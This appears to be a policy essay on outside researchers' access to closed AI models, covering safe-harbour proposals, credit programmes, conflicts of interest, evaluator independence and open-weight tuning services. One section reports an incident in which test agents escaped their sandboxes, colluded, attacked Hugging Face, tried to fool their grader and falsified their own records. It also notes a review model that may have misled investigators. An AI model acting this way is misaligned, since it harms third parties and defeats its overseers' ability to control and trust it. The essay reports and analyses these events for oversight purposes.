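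They proposed that companies make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, including giving the company time to fix a problem before publication. Companies would also make a technical commitment not to close these researchers' accounts. They could do this by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or by reviewing suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

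The legal worry came mainly from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The team's closest example from generative AI was a lawsuit by the *New York Times* against OpenAI. In its defence, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

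*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review published that August, suggests that the first of these laws is less threatening than it sounds. The review, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, studied six providers using company documents and interviews with researchers. It cites *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a database does not break the act by using it for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account has arguably only broken the terms of service. The law remains unclear, though, and a small non-profit may not want to be the test case.

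Jonathan Weiss had already tried to remove the second legal risk by petitioning in June 2023 for an exemption from the copyright act for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides such requests on the advice of the US Copyright Office, refused it in October 2024. The Office found that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them. This is probably right for most alignment researchers, who have much more reason to fear losing an account than being sued. A copyright exemption would not oblige a company to keep their accounts open.

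### How much the companies have conceded

OpenAI made the clearest concession. Before the study was published, it saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The scope is no clearer now, because researchers have to reconcile that protection with a ban on unsolicited safety testing.

In a February 2025 brief, eleven months after the proposal, Stanford HAI found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. The people who wrote the brief had also worked on the original study, so they were judging the response to their own request.

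OpenAI has since started paying outsiders for some safety findings as well as security flaws. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general ways of bypassing OpenAI's content rules unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, a finding must be consistently reproducible, concern an active product that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and come with clear steps for fixing it. These requirements suit someone who discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI agent leak private data, but they suit alignment research much less. For example, emergent misalignment was an important finding about how training works, yet nobody could have supplied clear steps for fixing it in early 2025.

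Organisations that a provider selects get far more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and rules on publication. It offers much deeper access than the 2024 proposal asked for, but does not address the proposal's main request, which was to protect anyone who follows the rules, whether or not the provider has selected them. Under its usage policies, OpenAI can likewise grant exceptions case by case, but only to approved partners for approved uses.

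### Credits and their conditions

Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in free credits through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which the company reopened in February 2025. The credits last twelve months and work on any publicly available model. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with limited resources to apply.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university, research non-profit or other research organisation, and must be in a country where OpenAI sells its API. The company checks that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's priorities. Credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a student who moves to another university has to apply again. OpenAI won't extend unused credits or top up a grant, but researchers can submit a new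 application in either case.

The timetable is awkward for short projects. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies in early April would wait until late July or August, which is longer than a typical MATS project lasts.

The full grant of $1,000 is also modest. At 2024 prices, it would have covered about two-thirds of the cost of a GPT-4o study with 24 training runs. Since May 2026, groups that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model before then have been unable to spend their credits on fine-tuning. The grant can still pay for many prompting experiments on the cheaper models.

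OpenAI lists a broad range of interests, including alignment, robustness, misuse and interpretability. Its questions include how models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can extract the knowledge hidden inside them. But the grant gives researchers the same access as paying customers, without weights or activations, so they can study these questions only through a model's outputs.

OpenAI invites grant proposals on red teaming but reminds applicants that its usage policies still apply. An approved proposal might make the testing "solicited", but the programme doesn't guarantee this. Researchers who receive a warning or lose access because of their safety work can appeal through the same help centre as ordinary customers. Harrington and Vermeulen had recommended a fast track for researchers. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also allow the company to suspend or cancel a credit balance,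 and to change the terms by posting a new version.

Anthropic ran a similar scheme in 2024 and reviewed applications about every four weeks, which made it much easier to fit into a fellowship. Google had no equivalent then, according to the same review, though by 2025 it offered academics credits and higher usage limits through its Gemini Academic Program. OpenAI and Anthropic also donated credits to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing resources with researchers. OpenAI gave $1.25 million for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic's credits were not for research on model safety, which is odd because the company describes itself as focused on safety.

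Harrington and Vermeulen worry that companies use their position to favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. The selection criteria allow this, and Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. This impression is weak evidence, because people who know OpenAI's staff may also write better applications, and nobody outside the company can compare the accepted proposals with the rejected ones.

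### Has fear of suspension held research back?

Critics argue that these rules have a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid useful research because they fear the consequences. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

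The study describes only one case in detail, and it involves image generation. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the study's co-authors, worked with Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney could produce near-copies of copyrighted films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars, and blocked the credit cards and email addresses he might have used to open new ones. This is a clear example of a company shutting out a critic who embarrassed it, but Midjourney was the strictest of the four companies, and the work had little in common with alignment experiments on language models.

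Many researchers also told the team that they waited for someone else to try a method first and then stayed close to what that person had done. Some said they chose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or worked on text when images might have been more revealing. Others shared findings only with close contacts because they weren't sure what they could safely publish. Sharing results only in private is harmful even if no company ever punishes anyone, because other groups can't check results they haven't seen.

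These accounts came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the team acknowledges that they leave out people who were deterred from the work altogether, which could hide much of the effect. But people who join a campaign for a safe harbour are more likely than most to have had a bad experience, so the sample could also exaggerate it. The accounts are therefore evidence that fear exists, but they can't establish how common it is.

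Researchers' later publications suggest that fear did not stop the field. The study itself cites three papers from 2023 that used companies' own fine-tuning services to remove safety training, and dozens of other attacks on deployed systems. It describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax", and Harrington and Vermeulen also thought enforcement rates were quite low. In the conference count, about one safety paper in eight was on red-teaming. After Betley and colleagues reported that they had made GPT-4o broadly harmful, OpenAI's own researchers studied the problem and published their findings.

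But the rules could still deter some research even when many papers are published. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could close their account for attacking a model on their own computer. If the rules move risky experiments from closed models to open ones, the number of papers may stay the same while outsiders learn less about the products that most people use.

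Nobody seems to have collected the evidence needed to measure this. A survey could ask a random sample of safety researchers, including those who work only on open models, which projects they had dropped and why. Another study could check whether experiments on OpenAI's models became less adventurous after October 2025, compared with experiments on open-weight models. Even then, the effect of the rules would be hard to separate from that of new models, prices and research trends.

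There is little direct evidence that providers' rules have deterred fine-tuning experiments. OpenAI's screening of training data stopped one group from tuning GPT-4.1 as a safety monitor, but the group still pursued its research question. The limits of what OpenAI sold seem to have constrained the small groups that studied emergent misalignment much more than its prohibitions did.

### Why providers do not simply exempt researchers

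Providers have good reason to be cautious, because attackers and safety researchers trying to exploit a weakness "look the same" to them, as Harrington and Vermeulen put it. Both may ask for malware, try the same jailbreak a thousand times or train a model to stop refusing. A company that sees only prompts and answers can't tell what the user intends, and if it exempted researchers from the rules, criminals would claim to be researchers.

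Being a genuine researcher isn't enough to justify access. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, from September 2026, concerns people who were doing research. Academic credentials are also easy to fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposedly Israel-based "expert community" whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. That group might well have passed a quick check of an applicant's institution.

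OpenAI separately defends the rule against training substitutes by arguing that training another model on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The rule also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. It would be more convincing as a safety measure if it depended on how dangerous the new model was, instead of treating a harmless open-weight grader the same as a powerful rival chatbot.

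Longpre and colleagues answer the point about intentions by judging people's conduct instead of their identity. Their safe harbour would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the disclosure rules, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This works well for flaws that a company can repair, such as a new jailbreak, but badly where a single answer could do lasting harm. Once a model has given someone a usable method for making a pathogen, it is too late to find out that they lied about their purpose, so companies have good reason to require approval in advance for such research.

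Most alignment experiments are far from that line. Researchers can study emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad career advice, and the tuned model's alarming answers are mostly useless to anyone planning harm. A provider could protect this work while keeping strict limits on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Companies have loosened enforcement before, at least briefly. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public red-teaming event through special connections that let participants enter forbidden prompts without being banned. Participants used secure laptops and reported what they found through an agreed process.

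An event with supervised laptops is much easier to control than research across hundreds of universities, and extending the idea would take staff and money. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested letting universities and non-profits vouch for their own researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The companies would no longer have to judge every applicant, but they would still choose which organisations to trust. Longpre and colleagues warn that the companies might leave out their sharpest critics.

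## When the provider has an interest in the findings

A company that chooses which researchers to trust also stands to gain or lose from what they find. A paper showing that a model can become harmful may drive customers away from the model's provider or strengthen the case for regulation.

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money or a career, could improperly influence someone's judgement about their main task. The US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar definition in 2009. Because the term describes circumstances, a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in any case about that company, even if the ruling is fair. Saying that an AI provider has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse it of acting improperly.

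A provider can also benefit from alarming findings, which can make its models look powerful, damage a competitor, or support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. Sacks was a political opponent of the company, and his accusation proves little. But because either kind of finding can benefit a provider, counting papers with reassuring findings would not be enough to detect bias.

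### How an interest could affect research

A provider's interest could reach a published result in at least five ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Route | What happens | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of who gets access | The provider admits friendly researchers and turns away critics | Critics get refused more often than equally qualified applicants |
| Review before publication | The provider cuts or softens passages | Drafts are harsher than the published versions, and the cuts fall on damaging evidence |
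| Funding | The provider pays for studies likely to suit it | Funded studies reach more favourable results than unfunded ones on the same question |
| Hoped-for jobs | Researchers avoid annoying a future employer | People who later join a company criticised it less beforehand than their peers did |
| Self-censorship | Researchers drop claims to protect a relationship | Almost nothing in public, unless the researchers admit it or someone sees the drafts |

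None of these signs is conclusive. A company may refuse a critic's request because its staff are busy, and may cut a passage because it would help a rival. Comparing many similar studies, some with company involvement and some without, gives stronger evidence. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for decades.

### Drug trials and Facebook feeds

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison. Published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, it covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent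 studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The difference must therefore come from something those checks miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Some of it may not be bias, since companies might sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work. Still, a careful reader of any single paper would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

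Research on social media is a closer parallel, because the company controls the system under study. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not pay them, and it agreed not to block papers because of their findings. The lead academics had the final say over the text, but Meta's staff handled the raw data.

In one of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched random groups of Facebook and Instagram users from their usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months the users' political attitudes had barely changed, and on Facebook the newest-first feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. Readers could easily conclude that the algorithm was fairly harmless and even kept out misinformation.

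Bagchi and colleagues challenged that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They pointed out that during the experiment, Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They estimated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The comparison group had therefore been using a feed with less misinformation than usual.

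The original experiment was still a valid comparison of the two feeds during those months. The criticism shows that good contract terms are not enough when the company can alter what the researchers are studying, but it does not show that Meta wanted to influence the experiment. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, considered the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it.

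### A customer is not a sponsored author

The comparison with drug trials does not fit most of the experiments that small groups ran on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A drug company that sponsors a trial usually knows about the trial and helps choose its question and design. A group that fine-tuned GPT-4o at list price chose its own question, and OpenAI had no right to see a draft and may not have known about the experiment until the paper came out. Three of the five routes of influence remain: the hope of a job, self-censorship and, for groups that wanted free credits again, a weak form of funding.

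Emergent misalignment is the obvious test of whether a provider's interest in the findings affects research, because the finding embarrassed OpenAI. Betley and colleagues published it freely, and other groups could still buy the same training jobs for more than a year. OpenAI researchers then studied the effect and found it in further models. They also reported that a few hundred good examples could largely repair a misaligned model. That result was more comforting, but *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* had already tested a similar repair from outside the company.

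This is good evidence that OpenAI did not routinely suppress unwelcome findings by its customers. It is weaker evidence about subtler influences, because nobody outside can count the papers that researchers softened or never wrote. The finding also described a weakness of language models in general, which OpenAI's competitors shared. A paper showing that only OpenAI's models misbehaved might have been less welcome.

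Much of this freedom existed because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to nearly anyone. Once the service ends, outsiders will need a special arrangement to retrain one of the company's closed models, and the company will know in advance who is asking and probably why.

### What companies study themselves

Employees have a much stronger conflict of interest than customers, because the company pays them and decides whether to publish their work. This is likely to affect the subjects of company papers as well as their conclusions.

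In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, examined the subjects of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They selected these from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing before a model's release, while their attention to problems in released models, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

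A company has an obvious motive to avoid some of these subjects. A paper on copyright could help people who are suing it, and a paper on addictive features could be used as evidence in a hearing. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, which is that only companies have the unreleased models, so they are best placed to study alignment before release and may expect universities to study the rest. But universities mostly lack records of how people use the products, which is why Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outsiders access to such data. Hosted fine-tuning could not fill this gap, because OpenAI's customers could retrain a model but learned nothing about its millions of other users.

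Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what work company researchers proposed but were not allowed to publish, and only scattered accounts exist. eWeek describes a researcher who left OpenAI and accused it of silencing research. Other insiders, speaking anonymously to WIRED, suggested that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. These accounts concern economic research and come from a former employee with a grievance and from anonymous sources, so they are at most a hint about alignment research.

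A dispute in October 2026 concerned OpenAI's dismissal of safety team members who had been involved in investigating a serious incident with its own AI agents, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The timing alone does not show that they were dismissed because of the investigation. But employees have far more reason than outside researchers to be careful about angering OpenAI, because they risk losing a salary rather than an account.

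### Fellowships that providers pay for

Researchers on provider-funded fellowships are somewhere between employees and ordinary customers. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026, gives outside researchers credits for the company's models but no access to its internal systems, so their technical access is much like that of other customers. OpenAI's influence comes from selecting the fellows, supporting their work, and the chance of a job afterwards.

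Anthropic has run a fellowship for longer, and the company reported in its call for applications for 2026 that over 40% of an earlier group had joined it full-time. For someone early in a career, the prospect of a job may matter more than the money. A fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to pick questions that interest the company's staff and avoid ones that would make them uncomfortable, even if nobody mentions it.

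Subliminal learning shows how hard it is to recognise bias in a particular case. Several of the researchers who discovered it were Anthropic fellows, and their clearest results came from OpenAI's models. A simpler explanation than bias is that OpenAI sold fine-tuning of strong models while Anthropic sold hardly any, so researchers anywhere would have used OpenAI's. A suspicious reader could still see a company funding bad news about its main competitor, although the finding also applied to any company that trains one model on another's output, including Anthropic.

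Researchers could test whether company money or the hope of a job biases these fellows' work by comparing them with MATS scholars, who are at a similar stage and work for a similar length of time. If so, fellows should report faults in their sponsor's models less often than MATS scholars with similar projects do. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and it would be imperfect because some MATS mentors work at the same companies and many scholars want the same jobs.

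### Who chooses and pays outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and companies sometimes refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI either, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

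These refusals show that the companies control access, but not that they feared the results. If they had, the models they withheld should be worse than the ones they submitted. The institute could only partly check this, by testing the public version after release.

Companies can also choose evaluators by paying them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). One client's fees hardly matter to a firm as large as Accenture, but they may matter a good deal to the team that does the work.

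METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has stricter funding rules. It relies mainly on donations, has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier companies. These rules remove most of the financial conflict, but METR does accept free use of the companies' models and still depends on them for access.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

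In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks got out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

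The findings were unflattering. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program they thought would grade their work. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

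OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement and state whether important information was missing. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR reported no other cuts that were important to its conclusions.

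The scope of the investigation probably mattered more than the redactions, because an accurate investigation can still leave out the question on which the company looks worst. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope. Agents gained administrator access to an internal system in June and caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents set up their main message board the next day. METR included these events in its timeline, but the seven questions it had to answer did not include whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests.

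OpenAI described the process more favourably in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It wrote that it had investigated thoroughly, engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and others to validate key findings, and used the METR and Redwood assessment in its own analysis. It attributed the incident mainly to a research prototype that it had never meant to release. METR's evidence supports this attribution, since about 95% of the agents involved were copies of that prototype. However, METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its other claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day of publication, that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the incident.

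METR also credits OpenAI with real cooperation. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. It shared more than a thousand transcripts and attested that they were unredacted. The return invitations suggest that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable verdict.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their tools as well. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credits, 400 times the largest grant in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.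 These concerns had nothing to do with OpenAI's wishes, but an investigator who didn't depend on OpenAI might have been freer to use another company's model as a check.

### Softening claims to keep a relationship

Self-censorship usually leaves no trace, but METR described its own. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the investigators say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

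Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with private information about how they used and monitored those models. Any company could drop out before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR rarely objected to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

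METR gives its relationships with the companies as part of its reason for dropping the claim. Any careful author drops claims that are weak and beside the point, but the public can't know whether METR would have kept a similar claim about a company it didn't need. Researchers could be biased without any pressure from the company, simply because they expect to want access again next year.

METR's openness about its compromises should not count against it too heavily. A group that made the same compromises and kept quiet would look more independent, and small groups that hope for credits, fellowships or jobs do not customarily disclose such things.

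### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

The terms for outside evaluators have improved since 2025. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous uses, a non-disclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. By early 2026, the companies in the pilot could redact their own information but could not block the joint report.

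In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had been privately negotiating for significant control over publication. The report relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

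According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, said the disagreement is hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

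*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with decided their own methods, findings and publications. It confirmed that it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large. The sources dated the demands for strict control to 5 October or earlier, and one thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

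The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. Anthropic concedes that it can hold back reports by new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's answer is compatible with the promise only if "secret details" has a narrow meaning. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since evaluators may move between rival companies, but a company could also use it to justify removing something embarrassing. An outsider who sees only the redacted text can't tell which of these reasons was behind a redaction.

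Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publications. It could still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of its models' design, and METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

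METR's next reports, from 5 November, give some idea of what a right to redact can mean in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the categories it had described in October, so the assessment may have come under a separate agreement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

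METR disagreed with Anthropic despite redaction on this scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A year earlier, after reviewing another of the company's risk reports, METR had judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers have good reason to take both judgements seriously, but they can't examine most of the evidence behind the November assessment, and another evaluator could do so only if Anthropic gave it access.

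## Whether open models and other access remove the dependence

METR could get its evidence about Anthropic's research only from Anthropic, so it had to accept the redactions. Most alignment researchers have more choice, because they don't need one particular company's model. They can download an open-weight model, tune one on a rented service, or apply for time on a public supercomputer. If they need a closed model, they can try to become one of the outsiders its provider gives access to. We can compare these substitutes with the service that OpenAI is closing by asking whether anyone can withdraw them, who sets the rules, and who has a stake in the results.

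### Downloaded weights

Once researchers have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it. The licence may set conditions, but the developer usually won't hear about an experiment until the results appear. The developer still has an interest in those results, as OpenAI did in emergent misalignment, but can do little about them. Anyone who distrusts a finding can download the same model and repeat the work.

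The developer can stop releasing new models, though. Large models are expensive to train, and most people who download one pay nothing to the company that made it. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If releases stopped, researchers would keep the models they already had, but after a few years those models might be a poor guide to the systems then in use.

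### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are currently a few months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

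The lag grows every day until somebody releases a stronger open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

It also depends on the skill. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For computer security, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten through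 most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

For fine-tuning experiments, open models are now ahead of closed ones. The strongest models OpenAI ever let ordinary customers fine-tune date from April 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from about September 2026. A student who can alter Kimi's weights is therefore working with a much more capable model than any that Evans and others could fine-tune through OpenAI. A group that must avoid Chinese models, perhaps because of its institution's rules, would start with a model about three months behind Kimi.

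Running such a model is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and need nine servers with eight H100 chips apiece. At the 2024 rental price of $3 an hour per chip, a week would cost about $36,000. Storing the weights at a quarter of that size would reduce this to three servers and about $12,000, which is still far beyond the budgets of most fellowship projects.

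### Tuning open models on Tinker

Hosted tuning of open-weight models avoids most of this expense. The best-known service for researchers is probably Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Anyone has been able to sign up since December 2025, according to the company's notice from that month, *Tinker*. Newcomers whom OpenAI has turned away since May 2026 can therefore sign up too.

OpenAI's customers upload a file and wait for a finished model. On Tinker, customers write the training program themselves and run it on their own computer, while the model stays on Thinking Machines' chips. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four basic commands. The first runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradients, the second uses the gradients to update the weights, the third gets answers from the model, and the fourth saves its current state. A typical program repeats the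 first two commands a few hundred or a few thousand times, and uses the others whenever the researcher wants to see how the model is changing.

This arrangement lifts several of the limits that held back research on OpenAI's service. Customers choose the training objective, which OpenAI set itself. They can save the model partway through training and test whether stopping early prevents emergent misalignment, as Schreiber and Goldstein found it did with open-weight models. For reinforcement learning, they write the rewards in their own code instead of choosing from a provider's list of approved graders.

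However, Tinker trains LoRA adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared in a Qwen model when they tuned all the weights. To test whether another effect results from using LoRA, a researcher would still need to tune all the weights on machines outside Tinker.

According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, customers can download the trained weights and either merge them into a complete model or keep them as a small adapter that runs on top of the original public model. They can then study the model's activations, which OpenAI never allowed. The download omits part of the training state, such as the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its next step, so another host could run the model or train it further but couldn't resume the interrupted run exactly.

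In *hereditary weights*, Conmy published 77 adapters and full models, some exported from Thinking Machines' Tinker service and others trained on local machines. Anyone can load them without asking the company.

Moving the training itself takes more work, because a program written for Tinker's commands won't run on another service unless somebody builds a compatible one. Thinking Machines seems open to that, since it invited outsiders in *Tinker* (2025), a call for community projects, to write a clean version of the Tinker interface that people could run on their own machines.

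### What Tinker's owner can still do

Thinking Machines can withdraw models from its service. According to its price list, *Models & Pricing*, it withdrew 19 open-weight models on 12 June 2026, including Qwen3-32B, which Chua and colleagues had compared with GPT-4.1, and a version of Qwen3-235B. It also plans to retire DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 October. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the only open-weight models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found the insecure-code effect.

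A group halfway through a study of Qwen3-32B in June would have had its work disrupted, but it could have exported its tuned models before the deadline, downloaded the original model from a public site and continued on rented chips. Users of GPT-4.1 will not have that option in January 2027. Replacing a lost host is harder for the two large models, because a group needs several servers and someone who can run them.

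Thinking Machines also decides who may have an account and on what terms. It reports that its first users were AI researchers, but that demand from businesses has since shifted its focus towards speed, security and running finished models. OpenAI closed its service when its business customers stopped needing it, and Thinking Machines could do the same. A researcher would then lose convenience and perhaps some weeks of work, but would still have the model.

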